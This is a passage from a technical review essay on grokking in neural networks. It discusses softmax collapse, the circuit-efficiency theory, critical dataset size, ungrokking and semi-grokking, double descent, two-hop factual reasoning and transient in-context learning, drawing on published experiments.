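Grokking without weight decay is usually slower and often much harder to produce, although it should be common if gradient descent has this preference anyway. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) traces part of the difficulty to limited numerical precision. The softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, adds up exponentials that may differ enormously in size. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct logit leads by about 17, adding the exponential of a wrong answer no longer changes the total. The correct answer's probability is then computed as exactly 1 and its loss as exactly 0. The part of the gradient that would raise the correct logit disappears, and training can stall before the network generalises.

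The paper calls this failure softmax collapse. Higher-precision numbers prevent it, as does replacing the softmax with StableMax, which avoids such extreme exponentials. With StableMax, networks grokked on the usual tasks without regularisation. The paper concludes that neither regularisation nor a falling weight norm is necessary for grokking.

The rounding problem explains why grokking without weight decay often fails, but not why the generalising circuit comes to dominate when training continues. Weight decay may also help by keeping the logits small enough to avoid the rounding problem. Runs with and without weight decay in 32-bit arithmetic could therefore differ in rounding error as well as in the pressure towards small weights.

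*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reviews work in which removing the part of the gradient that points along the weights made generalisation much faster. That part mainly makes the existing weights larger. Without it, the norm hardly changes, so a network that already gets every training answer right can lower its loss only by producing larger logit leads with the same norm. Training then favours efficiency even without a penalty on the weights, which fits the efficiency theory.

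### When memorisation leaves some loss behind

Gradient descent can also converge late to the generalising solution when that solution is no more efficient, if memorisation fits the training data slightly less well. Gning and Dohmatob (2026) study an example of this in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, using a model simple enough to solve.

Each example in their model has a label $y$ of 1 or −1. One core feature equals $\varepsilon y$, where ε is small, so it is a weak but reliable signal of the label. There are also $d$ nuisance features, random numbers unrelated to the label. The model's output is the core feature multiplied by $uv$, plus a weighted sum of the nuisance features. The two factors $u$ and $v$ make the core feature slow to learn, as in Varma and colleagues' simulation. Training minimises squared error with an optional weight decay of strength λ.

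With a limited number of examples, the nuisance features correlate with some of the labels by chance, and training uses these correlations to fit the data. Training accuracy can be nearly perfect at this stage. But if there are fewer nuisance features than examples, they can't match every label exactly, and some squared error remains. Reducing this error increases the weight on the core feature, on a timescale proportional to 1/ε. As the core feature accounts for more of each label, the nuisance weights shrink and test accuracy rises. None of this requires weight decay. If there are more nuisance features than examples, they can fit the labels exactly, and the model ends at chance accuracy on new data.

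In one experiment, with 400 examples, 360 nuisance features and an ε of 0.01, the model grokked without weight decay. Gning and Dohmatob do not compare the norms of the two solutions, but we can. Fitting the labels through the core feature alone takes a squared norm of 200, while the best fit through the nuisance features takes about 9. The generalising solution is far less efficient, but the model still learns it because it removes error that the nuisance features can't.

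Weight decay then works against generalisation. If $q$ is the share of the squared error that the nuisance features leave behind, the final contribution of the core feature is

$$\theta_*=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon q}\right)$$

so it vanishes when λ reaches εq. In the same experiment $q$ was about 0.1, and a weight decay of 0.001 was enough to prevent grokking. With a stronger core feature, an ε of 0.1, the model grokked at every weight decay they show.

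It is unclear how far this applies to modular arithmetic. A transformer that has memorised its equations can usually keep lowering cross-entropy by making its logits larger, so memorisation doesn't reach a hard limit as it does in this model. But the example shows that late generalisation doesn't by itself prove that the generalising circuit is more efficient.

### From fixed features to learned ones

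Other explanations start from how much a network has to change to fit its training data. In the two-factor weight, if both factors start at 10, raising their product by 1 takes a change of half a per cent in each. If both start at 0.1, each must become about ten times as large. In the first case the product responds almost linearly, because each factor's effect on it depends on the size of the other, which barely changes.

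A network with large starting weights or a large output scale can behave in the same way. Many tiny weight changes are enough to fit the training data, so the internal features stay close to their random starting values. Researchers call this lazy training. A linear combination of random features can fit the training answers without capturing the rule. If training continues to change the features (the rich regime), the network may find features that suit the task, and test accuracy rises late.

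Kumar and colleagues (2024) proposed that grokking is this transition from lazy to rich training. According to Song and Ye's summary of their work, the delay depends on the output scale, the dataset size and how well the initial features match the task. Lyu and colleagues (2024) proved that grokking occurs in specific models with large starting weights and small weight decay, because training favours different solutions early and late. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) cites their proof that larger starting weights or weaker weight decay lengthens the delay.

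Much of this is compatible with circuit efficiency. The lazy-to-rich account explains why the first solution uses poor features and why better features take time to learn. Efficiency could still explain why the later solution replaces the first, particularly in Lyu and colleagues' setting, where some weight decay remains. Gning and Dohmatob suggest that the lazy-to-rich transition may itself reflect the kind of separation between fast and slow learning that they found.

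### Large starting weights

Liu and colleagues' explanation in *Omnigrok* also involves large starting weights, but it emphasises the weight norm more. With very large starting weights, a network memorises quickly, and regularisation then takes a long time to bring the norm down to a "Goldilocks zone" in which the network generalises. Varma and colleagues accept this explanation for tasks outside arithmetic, where they think large weights cause the slow learning their theory requires. They expect slow learning in modular arithmetic to have another cause.

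Holding the norm fixed is one way to test whether a network has to reach such a zone. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* describes an experiment that rescaled the weights after every training step to keep the norm at a chosen multiple of the value at which the network would normally grok. Networks grokked at every level from 0.85 to 1.15 times that value, but grokking time rose exponentially with the norm, increasing about nineteenfold over the range. Changing the learning rate altered the time only about twofold. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect.

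So the norm in this experiment seems to control how quickly the network generalises, but not whether it does. The same paper reports that normalisation layers, which reset the scale of a network's internal signals, altered the effect. This fits the earlier evidence that the norm acts mainly through the scale of the logits.

The slow-shrinking account has trouble with zero weight decay, because nothing would then bring the norm down. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives the delay from the rate at which weight decay removes the components that keep test error high. When weight decay is weak, the predicted delay is proportional to

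$$\frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda}$$

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay, and β is the momentum, the share of each update that carries over to the next. Kim finds that delays on modular addition follow this scaling. As λ approaches zero, however, the formula gives an infinite delay, so grokking without weight decay needs some other mechanism.

### Loss spikes

Thilak and colleagues proposed in 2022 that sudden spikes in the loss could be such a mechanism. They found that networks trained with adaptive optimisers sometimes go through repeated bursts of instability late in training, which they called slingshots, and that these often accompany grokking when there is no explicit regularisation. Adaptive optimisers divide each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, so even when the loss is almost zero and the gradients are tiny, the updates can stay large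 enough to move the network away from a solution it has already reached. After the spike, it may converge to a different solution.

This could explain how a network leaves a memorising solution, but not why the next solution should generalise. Spikes are also not necessary for grokking in general. Varma and colleagues saw none in most of their experiments, which used weight decay. Gning and Dohmatob's model groks without weight decay under ordinary gradient descent, which has no adaptive updates.

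### What would separate the explanations

A rising weight norm during generalisation isn't necessarily evidence against efficiency, because the logits can rise too. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* reports that networks trained on modular addition with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights grokked while their Euclidean norm increased. Theorem D.4 covers this penalty if we measure each circuit's efficiency with the norm being penalised. A circuit that needs a small sum of absolute weights can then win even if its Euclidean norm is larger. The same networks also grokked with a penalty on the singular values of the weight matrices, which the theorem doesn't cover.

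Other evidence suggests that changes in the network's representations matter beyond the total norm. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) compared networks with matched norms and found that spectral entropy, which measures how evenly a representation spreads over its possible directions, fell before test accuracy rose. Since the rotation circuit uses only a few frequencies, this fall may just reflect the circuit forming. It doesn't show whether the circuit wins because it is efficient.

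Varma and colleagues' reply predicts a different delay from Kim's. If the speed of the transition is proportional to weight decay plus a constant background effect of strength $\lambda_0$, the delay should vary as $1/(\lambda+\lambda_0)$. If $\lambda_0$ is 0.1, reducing weight decay from 1 to 0.1 would multiply the delay by 5.5, whereas Kim's formula gives 10. Reducing it from 1 to zero would multiply the delay by 11 rather than make it infinite. Testing this would require lowering weight decay to zero while preventing softmax collapse, since a stalled run would otherwise look like an infinite delay.

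Song and Ye ran some experiments without weight decay and could identify both a crossing of the learning times and the beginning of consistent grokking for two of the six primes they tried. In those two cases, grokking began at about a quarter of the predicted model size. But they left dropout on, which is also a regulariser, so these runs don't show what gradient descent does by itself. They also tried initial weights at half and twice the usual scale, which could have tested the lazy-to-rich account, but only 5 of the 15 comparisons gave usable results.

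A more direct test of efficiency would use a task in which the generalising circuit needs more norm than the memorising one, and train the network without weight decay, dropout or adaptive updates. If implicit regularisation favours efficient circuits, the network should keep memorising. If it still generalised late, the cause would have to be something other than efficiency, such as training loss that memorisation can't remove. Gning and Dohmatob's model does generalise late in this case, but no one seems to have run the test on the transformers for which Varma and colleagues proposed their theory.

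## How the amount of data changes the winner

A memorising circuit can be more efficient than a generalising one when the training set is small. Storing the answers to five training examples takes very little parameter norm, while the rotation circuit for modular addition needs all its circles and trigonometric identities regardless of the number of examples. Varma and colleagues argue that the generalising circuit becomes the more efficient one as the training set grows. Most of the evidence for their theory comes from tests of this claim.

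### Why the efficiencies should cross

For networks trained to convergence with weight decay, efficiency should, on average, stay the same or fall as the dataset grows. Suppose we train one network on a dataset and another on the same data plus one new example. If the second network were more efficient, it would also have been a better solution for the smaller dataset, and training should have found it there.

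Adding a training example lowers a circuit's efficiency if the circuit doesn't already predict that example correctly. A generalising circuit usually does, so its efficiency stays about the same. A memorising circuit gets nearly every new example wrong and needs extra parameter norm to store the answer, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. The critical dataset size is the number of training examples at which the two circuits are equally efficient. We should expect grokking well above this size and continued memorisation well below it.

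Some tasks may have no such crossing, because if there are few possible questions, memorising all of them may still take less norm than generalising. This might be why Power and colleagues' networks never generalised on one of their formulas, although training may also have been too short.

The toy model suggests how sharp the change should be. As an illustration (not one that Varma and colleagues give), suppose that each memorised example uses its own weights and takes the same norm. Squared norms add up, so the memorising circuit's norm grows as the square root of the number of examples, $D$. If κ is below 2, Theorem D.4 then gives

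$$\frac{w_{\text{gen}}}{w_{\text{mem}}}=\left(\frac{P_{\text{mem}}}{P_{\text{gen}}}\right)^{2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}=\left(\frac{D}{D_{\text{crit}}}\right)^{\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$$

where $D_{\text{crit}}$ is the critical dataset size. With twice that many examples, the generalising circuit is 2.8 times as strong as the memorising one if κ is 1.2, and 512 times as strong if κ is 1.8. If κ is 2 or more, the more efficient circuit has all the strength on either side of the crossing.

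The strength of weight decay, α, doesn't appear in this formula. It affects the circuits' total strength but not each circuit's share of it. Varma and colleagues therefore predict that the critical dataset size is the same for any weight decay above zero.

That prediction depends on both circuits having the same κ. If their κ values differ, weaker weight decay could change the winner, because it allows larger logits. Testing the prediction therefore also tests whether the two norms grow in the same way.

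### Measuring the two efficiencies

Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. They isolated memorisation by giving the training pairs random labels, and generalisation by training on large datasets and checking that the rotation circuit's pattern accounted for more than 95 per cent of the size of the logits. They varied the dataset size, the weight decay and the random seed (which sets the starting weights), then grouped the runs by the size of the correct logit.

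The memorising networks needed a larger parameter norm when they had more examples to store. The norm of the generalising networks didn't depend on the dataset size. Both results match the prediction.

Efficiency varied a lot between seeds around these averages, especially among the memorising networks, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones. Varma and colleagues suspect that many different circuits can carry out the same algorithm with different efficiencies. For example, a rotation circuit might need a larger norm with one set of frequencies than with another. The critical dataset size would then differ between runs.

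With the true labels, a network could memorise *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* as one fact, since they have the same answer. Random labels rule out this shortcut, but that should matter little near the crossing. In a random sample of 1,500 pairs, only about 175 also appear in reverse order, so the shortcut would save fewer than 90 stored answers.

### Taking examples away

If efficiency determines which circuit wins, a network that has already generalised should go back to memorising if it is trained further on a small enough subset of its training data. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. It is a special case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an ability during further training. Catastrophic forgetting usually results from training on new examples, but in ungrokking the experimenters only remove examples, and the network already answers all the remaining ones correctly.

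The networks were trained on all 12,769 pairs until they generalised perfectly, then trained further on a small subset. One set of runs used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds each. Training accuracy stayed perfect throughout, but with the smallest subsets test accuracy fell to almost zero, so the networks failed on pairs they had previously answered correctly.

Final test accuracy dropped steeply over a narrow range of subset sizes. The curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, as the theory predicts. Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine other tasks that involved modular arithmetic or combining permutations. They found ungrokking in many of these tasks, and in most of those cases the subset size at which accuracy dropped didn't depend on weight decay.

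Ungrokking is the best evidence for the efficiency theory, because other explanations of grokking give no reason to expect it. If grokking is late because good internal features take a long time to learn, a network that already has them shouldn't lose them when it is trained on fewer examples. Large starting weights can't be the cause either, since these networks had already finished generalising under weight decay. The experiment uses weight decay, so it doesn't show whether gradient descent would converge to the same solution without it.

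At intermediate subset sizes, the final networks contained both circuits. The ratio of the generalising circuit's contribution to the memorising circuit's rose steadily with the number of examples, over six orders of magnitude. In the square-root illustration above, that rise over this range of sizes would require a κ of about 1.8. This estimate is rough because the measure tends to underestimate the memorising circuit's contribution, and the ratio becomes very large when that contribution is close to zero.

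### Stopping halfway

Near the critical dataset size, a network trained from scratch might end up with a mixture of circuits too. It would memorise first and improve much later, but only to a middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. Their theory allows semi-grokking but doesn't guarantee it, because the circuits in the toy model coexist only if κ is below 2.

Semi-grokking is difficult to produce. The time to grok rises very quickly as the dataset shrinks, and the critical size is well below the smallest dataset on which anyone had shown grokking. Results also vary between seeds, which makes it hard to choose a size at which the circuits will be evenly matched. Varma and colleagues therefore trained ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050, somewhat above their estimate of the critical size, hoping that the circuits would be evenly matched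 in some runs.

At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, and one run that Varma and colleagues show in detail reached a test accuracy of 83 per cent. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully. In one run with 1,532 examples, test accuracy rose to about 55 per cent after 8 million passes and stayed there for another 10 million. The parameter norm then dropped suddenly and test accuracy rose to 100 per cent. They speculate that training had produced a more efficient generalising circuit that took longer to learn.

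They also guess that many of the semi-grokked runs would have generalised fully with more training. If so, those six networks may have still been moving towards full generalisation rather than settling on a mixture of the two circuits. The ungrokking runs are better evidence that both circuits can persist, because networks that start from the generalising solution converge much sooner.

### Why the starting point matters

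The two sets of experiments give different estimates of where the crossing is. One network trained from scratch reached a test accuracy of about 70 per cent with around 2,000 examples, while networks that started from a generalising solution ended at about the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples.

The task is the same in both cases, so the most efficient possible circuits should be the same, but training finds different ones. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect the outcome. Some of the gap may also come from runs that hadn't finished.

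With 1,200 examples, say, a network might keep a generalising circuit it already has but fail to learn one from scratch. We then couldn't predict from the amount of data alone which solution the network ends with. This possibility also weakens the argument for the crossing, which assumes that training finds the more efficient solution whenever one exists.

### Later estimates of the threshold

Other researchers have reported much higher thresholds, partly because they stopped training sooner. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) put the critical size for modular addition and subtraction at about 25 per cent of the data, or nearly 2,900 examples for their modulus of 107. But they trained for only 15,000 to 30,000 passes, while the run with 1,532 examples described above needed about 18 million. Their threshold is the amount of data needed to generalise in the time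 allowed, which can be far above the amount at which the circuits are equally efficient.

They also got networks to generalise below this threshold by distillation, in which a student network learns to match a teacher's output probabilities. The teacher had grokked on modulus 113, and the student trained on modulus 107. With 20 per cent of the data, the student generalised quickly, even without weight decay and while its norm was rising. Networks trained normally on the same amount of data didn't generalise at all.

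Singh and colleagues take this as evidence against explanations based on weight decay. However, 20 per cent of the data is about 2,300 examples, which is above Varma and colleagues' estimate of the crossing, so the generalising circuit may already have been more efficient. Distillation also changes the loss. A circuit that only memorises the labels now has a higher loss than one that also matches the teacher, so the choice between them no longer depends on norm alone.

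Their experiments support the idea that the starting point matters. A network that had grokked on one modulus quickly learned the other when they trained it further, even on less data than their threshold.

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) found a sharp data threshold in a much smaller network, with 11,856 parameters. One task, with 10,000 possible questions, was to compute (*ab* + *cd*) modulo 10 from four digits. None of ten networks generalised when trained on about 8 per cent of the questions, four of ten did with 20 per cent, and all ten did with 30 per cent. When the modulus was 8, all ten generalised with 20 per cent.

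The network needed more data with modulus 10 than with modulus 8, which is hard to explain with a simple version of the theory. An answer with ten possible values takes more information to store than one with eight, so memorising should be less efficient and the network should need less data to learn the rule. The generalising circuit must therefore also have become less efficient or slower to learn.

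As weight decay increased, the proportion of Ootani's networks that generalised rose from 20 to 90 per cent, then fell to zero. This is compatible with the prediction that weight decay doesn't change the critical size, because that prediction applies to converged networks and Ootani trained for at most 1,500 passes. On simple addition, the networks' training accuracy was also only slightly ahead of their accuracy on new examples, so they hardly went through a memorising phase.

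Ootani's results also give a reason not to rely on single runs. In 49 of 300 same-seed comparisons, changing the number of processor threads, which affects rounding, changed whether the network generalised. The overall proportion of networks that generalised didn't change detectably.

More data doesn't necessarily make a network generalise sooner. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) examines whether generalisation keeps getting faster as the dataset grows past the threshold. It cites experiments from 2025 in which networks learned a rule from a smaller dataset but failed to learn it from a larger one in the time allowed. The efficiency argument doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't cover how quickly training builds the generalising circuit.

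### Larger networks and double descent

The threshold also depends on the size of the network. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They varied the dataset size and the hidden size (how many numbers the network uses to represent each symbol), and ran 11 seeds for each combination. Networks with a hidden size of 64 generalised almost perfectly from 3,000 examples, while those with a hidden size of 32 needed 4,000.

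Huang and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size falls as networks grow, but they infer this from final accuracy rather than comparing the norms of the two circuits at each size. Larger networks might instead learn the rule sooner. Varma and colleagues' networks had a hidden size of 128, and some generalised from about half as many examples as Huang and colleagues' largest networks needed, but only after millions of passes.

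Memorisation capacity, by contrast, rises with network size. Huang and colleagues measured it by giving networks random labels for all 12,769 pairs and counting how many they could learn. They combined this with the falling threshold to predict how increasingly large networks would behave on a fixed dataset.

The smallest networks can't memorise the whole dataset. They store some of the answers and then, in some runs, start to learn the rule, because that is the only way to reduce the remaining loss. Gning and Dohmatob's model generalises for a similar reason. The parameter norm rises in the small networks that start to learn the rule, whereas it falls during grokking in Huang and colleagues' larger networks. Somewhat larger networks can memorise the whole dataset, and if the dataset is smaller than their critical dataset size, they memorise it and never generalise. Even larger networks have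 a critical dataset size below the number of examples, so they grok.

Test accuracy should therefore rise, fall and rise again as networks grow. Researchers had already observed this pattern in other tasks and called it double descent, after the two falls in test error. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, it depended on the amount of data:

| Training examples | Test accuracy as hidden size increases |
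|---|---|
| 2,600 | Rises, falls to zero between hidden sizes of 24 and 40, then recovers |
| 3,000 | Rises, with a dip between hidden sizes of 28 and 36 |
| 4,000 or 5,000 | Rises throughout |

They also predicted that a harder rule would raise the critical size and deepen the dip. When the task was (*a* + *b*)² modulo 113, with 3,000 examples, accuracy did fall to zero at a hidden size of 24, which it had not done for plain addition.

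Some of Song and Ye's small networks skipped the memorising phase even though they had ample capacity to memorise, so a lack of capacity can't be the only reason small networks skip it.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues mixed 3,000 addition examples with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction examples that had random labels. With the subtraction examples added, a network needed to be about 1,570 times larger to generalise on addition. Going from 3,000 to 6,000 random examples made little difference. They explain that the network can only memorise the subtraction examples, so it learns the addition rule only when it has plenty of spare capacity.

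Norm may also explain this result. A network that has to memorise thousands of subtraction answers might be able to store the addition answers with the same mechanism and little extra norm. If so, the norm a circuit needs would depend on what else the network is doing, which no one has measured. The toy model instead gives each circuit a fixed norm.

### Reasoning from two facts

In modular addition, the generalising circuit doesn't have to store anything more as the dataset grows. Other rules depend on stored facts. To answer "When was Barack's wife born?", a network must combine two stored facts, who his wife is and when she was born, so even a generalising circuit must store more facts for each new person.

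Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied such questions using made-up facts. Their standard setting had 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts (atomic facts) and on some of the answers that follow from combining two (inferred facts). The network fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it answered fewer than 10 per cent of new combinations correctly. It took about 50 times as many steps to answer nearly all of them correctly.

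The speed of generalisation depended on the ratio of inferred to atomic facts in the training data. When Wang and colleagues added entities but held this ratio fixed, the gap between fitting the training data and generalising stayed about the same. They concluded that generalisation depends on a critical data distribution rather than a critical data size.

Counting the stored facts shows why. Let $A$ be the number of atomic facts and φ the number of inferred facts per atomic fact. The memorising circuit stores every fact separately. The generalising circuit looks up one atomic fact in its lower layers and another in its upper layers, so it stores at most two copies of each:

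$$N_{\text{mem}}=(1+\phi)A,\qquad N_{\text{gen}}\le 2A$$

The number of facts each circuit stores grows in proportion to $A$, so adding entities doesn't change which circuit stores more. Raising φ increases only the number the memorising circuit stores. At φ = 9, the memorising circuit stores at least five times as many facts as the generalising circuit.

This fits Varma and colleagues' argument if the generalising circuit's norm can also grow with the data. The winner then depends on which circuit's norm rises faster. With a fixed set of entities, adding inferred facts favours the generalising circuit, so that set would still have a critical dataset size. Adding entities at a fixed ratio raises both norms equally.

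The number of facts is only a rough stand-in for parameter norm. If every fact took the same norm, the circuits would be about equally efficient at a ratio of 1. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) puts the threshold for similar transformers at about 3.6 for slow generalisation and up to 18 for fast generalisation. Training time probably accounts for some of the difference. Wang and colleagues also confirmed their prediction that stronger weight decay speeds up grokking on this task, which would follow if weight decay favours the more efficient circuit.

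At a ratio of 18, the network got 96.7 per cent of new combinations right before it had finished fitting the training data. Efficiency alone doesn't explain why there was almost no memorising phase. With so many inferred facts to store, memorising probably became slower as well as less efficient.

The more efficient circuit may still generalise only partly. Wang and colleagues trained a network on some atomic facts that never appeared in a training question that combined facts, and even after 2 million steps it couldn't combine them. The upper layers need their own copy of a fact to use it in the second step, and no training question required the network to store that copy. When the task was instead to compare the attributes of two entities, the network looked up both facts in the same layers. One copy of each fact was enough, so the network generalised to facts it had seen only on their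 own.

A network that reuses the same layers could also answer two-step questions from a single copy of each fact. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer of this kind and tracked the intermediate answer, such as the name of Barack's wife, inside the network. They tested it on questions that combined facts it had seen only individually in training. The network fitted the training data after about 100,000 training steps and learned to find the right intermediate answers over the next 200,000. It reliably used them to reach the final answer only after about a million steps.

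He and colleagues then added training combinations that used each of these facts in both positions. The network reached the same solution within 300,000 steps, without the long delay. They conclude that during grokking, the network gradually applies a method of reasoning it already has to more facts.

When they added combinations that used the facts only in the second position, the test curve still looked like grokking, but their method no longer detected the intermediate answer. This suggests that the network had found another way to answer, so a late rise in test accuracy is not enough to identify the circuit behind it. However, the method detects an intermediate answer only if it can be decoded as a word, so the network might have represented it in some other form.

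The researchers also taught the trained networks 2,000 new facts. The networks that had used intermediate answers could immediately combine a new fact with an old one if the new fact came first. If it came second, these networks found the intermediate answer but failed to complete the reasoning. The networks that had only appeared to grok learned the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones. The study tested only transformers with shared layers and only a few ways of adding training data, so it isn't clear how common this kind of false grokking is.

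## Whether competing circuits are separate things

The toy model gives each circuit its own weights, so training can strengthen one and weaken another without changing anything they have in common. Some networks that researchers have examined internally fit this assumption well, but in others the competing solutions use the same components.

### A few neurons take over

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found two largely separate parts in a network that grokked. Each input was a string of 40 values, each 1 or −1, and the correct answer was the product of the values at three fixed positions. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons and had to learn the three positions from 1,000 examples. Test accuracy stayed at chance after training accuracy was perfect, then jumped to 100 per cent.

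To find the neurons responsible, Merrill and colleagues removed neurons one by one, those with the smallest incoming weights first, for as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. Before the jump, the predictions depended on a large part of the network. Afterwards they depended on six neurons in three of the five runs and on eight in the other two.

Eight neurons are enough because three values can form eight patterns, and each neuron can respond to one. There is also a six-neuron version. A four-neuron network can compute the same rule, but training never found it. This isn't surprising if training favours a small norm rather than few neurons. If we balance the weights between the two layers to minimise the norm, the paper's four-neuron network has a squared norm of 18, while an eight-neuron network can produce the same outputs with 16.

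Merrill and colleagues then traced the final six or eight neurons back through training. Their norms were similar to the other neurons' until shortly before the jump, when they grew rapidly while most of the others shrank towards zero. From then on, these few neurons alone could reproduce the full network's test predictions. When the researchers removed them, the remaining neurons' predictions matched the full network's less often than before the jump.

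The fall in agreement is weak evidence of competition. The full network's predictions had changed, so agreement would have fallen even if the remaining neurons had stayed the same. The shrinking norms are better evidence that these neurons lost strength.

This network also suits the toy model unusually well. Because it has one hidden layer, its output is a sum of the neurons' contributions, and every weight belongs to exactly one neuron. However we divide the neurons into groups, the groups' outputs and squared norms add up, as the toy model assumes. With two layers of weights, κ is 2, so the toy model predicts that the more efficient circuit ends up with all the strength. Merrill and colleagues also used a loss that falls to zero once every answer is right by a fixed margin, after which only weight decay acts on the weights. But in a transformer, two solutions can pass through the same layers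 and may share weights.

Even here, "memorising" may be the wrong word for the earlier solution. Merrill and colleagues also trained transformers on modular addition and division. Before grokking, the division network got almost no test questions right, but the addition network got some. Its accuracy matched the share of test questions that appeared in the training set with the two numbers swapped. So it had already learned that order doesn't matter in addition.

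### In-context learning that appears and then fades

Transformers can solve some tasks by in-context learning, which means working out the task from examples in the prompt without changing the weights. They can also solve these tasks by in-weights learning, which means recalling answers stored in the weights during training.

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a training task that a network can solve either by in-context learning or by memorising labels. Each input consisted of eight labelled pictures of handwritten characters, followed by one without a label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the last picture, so the network could copy their label. Every character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels instead. To test for in-context learning, the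 researchers gave the characters random new labels in each prompt, which made memorised labels useless. Accuracy on this test rose, then fell while the training loss was still decreasing.

This is almost grokking in reverse, since the more general solution, in-context learning, comes first and then disappears. It also happened without weight decay. When Singh and colleagues added a penalty on the squared weights, in-context learning lasted throughout training and in-weights learning faded instead, although in-context learning faded again if the penalty was too strong. They conclude that the in-context circuit needs a smaller weight norm. Varma and colleagues also suspect that efficiency explains this result, since in-context learning is a general method and weight decay should favour it when there is enough data.

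The less efficient solution therefore won when there was no penalty on norm. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is because in-context learning fits the training data slightly less well. A transformer finds the matching picture by attention, which mixes information from all earlier positions in varying proportions, so some information from the wrong pictures always gets through. Memorised labels don't have this problem, and even small gains in confidence in the right label lower the cross-entropy loss. If this explanation is right, the two solutions produce different logits on the training data, even though both can get every answer right.

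The researchers also found signs that the two solutions compete for space. In-context learning faded more slowly in wider networks. Extra width didn't consistently help networks trained on data that only in-context learning could solve, so it probably slowed the fading by reducing interference between the two solutions. In another experiment, in-context learning lasted longer when they applied weight decay only to the layers thought to store memorised labels, but not when they applied it only to the attention layers. They ran only two seeds of each experiment.

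Some theories of this change treat the solutions as separate predictors. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model with a gate that chooses between an in-context and an in-weight predictor, and identifies properties of the training data that make in-context learning emerge and later disappear. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer's output as a weighted average of two ideal predictors, one that assumes every new task is among those seen in training and another that assumes only that new tasks come from the same general distribution as the training tasks.

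In Wurgaft and colleagues' model, the weight on each predictor depends on how well it fits the data and how complex it is. Early in training, simplicity counts for more and the generalising predictor can dominate. As training continues, the memorising predictor's better fit outweighs its complexity. After fitting three free parameters, they predicted transformers' outputs almost perfectly in three kinds of task. But they made these predictions without looking at the transformers' weights, so the result doesn't show that the networks contained two separate mechanisms.

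### Rivals that share a layer

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of a two-layer transformer given prompts with only two labelled characters. The solution that eventually replaced in-context learning used memorised labels, but only to choose between the labels in the prompt, and it did barely better than chance when the correct label wasn't there. To see which solution was dominant at any point, the researchers swapped the two labels. The network gives the swapped label if it copies from the prompt, and the original if it relies on memory.

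Each layer contained eight attention heads, components that select earlier positions and copy information from them. During in-context learning, heads in the first layer attached information about each picture to the label that followed it. Heads in the second layer then found the label whose picture matched the last picture and copied that label to the output.

When the network switched to memorised labels, the second-layer heads hardly changed, but the first-layer heads switched from attending to the preceding picture to attending to the label itself. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by swapping weights between copies of the network saved at different stages of training. Earlier copies given the final second layer behaved as they had originally, except at the very start of training. Later copies given an earlier first layer showed the earlier behaviour.

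The two solutions share the second layer, so one can help the other form. When the researchers trained a network on prompts with reshuffled labels, which only in-context learning can solve, it learned very slowly. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of a network that had already switched to memorised labels. That layer might have kept traces of earlier in-context learning, so they repeated the experiment with second layers from a network trained only on data that in-context learning couldn't solve. These layers also helped, but only if they were taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences. Later ones had probably become too specialised.

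The help was limited, since a network that had fully learned to use memorised labels didn't develop in-context learning even when it was then trained on data that allowed both.

They reproduce this behaviour with a small model that extends the idea of a circuit as a product of factors:

$$\mathcal{L}=\bigl(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\mu\bigr)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

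Here *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are lists of adjustable numbers, the starred versions are their targets, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the next. In-context learning needs *a*, the memorised solution needs *d*, and both need *b* and *c*. The last term penalises having *a* and *d* at the same time. Removing the memorised solution's error brings the first part of the loss to zero whether μ is zero or positive, but removing in-context learning's error does so only if μ is zero.

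In the simulation, *d* had 160 entries and the other lists had 20 each, which made *d* slower to learn. In-context learning formed first, and then *a* fell back to zero as *d* caught up. The loss contains no weight decay, so the outcome depends on which solution can reach the lower loss, not on efficiency.

If μ is zero, the model predicts that the faster solution stays. To approximate this in a real network, Singh and colleagues made the matching picture in the prompt identical to the last picture, which makes it easier to find. In-context learning then persisted, and it also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer, which supports the earlier suggestion that it lost because matching was imperfect.

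### A race with a sharp threshold

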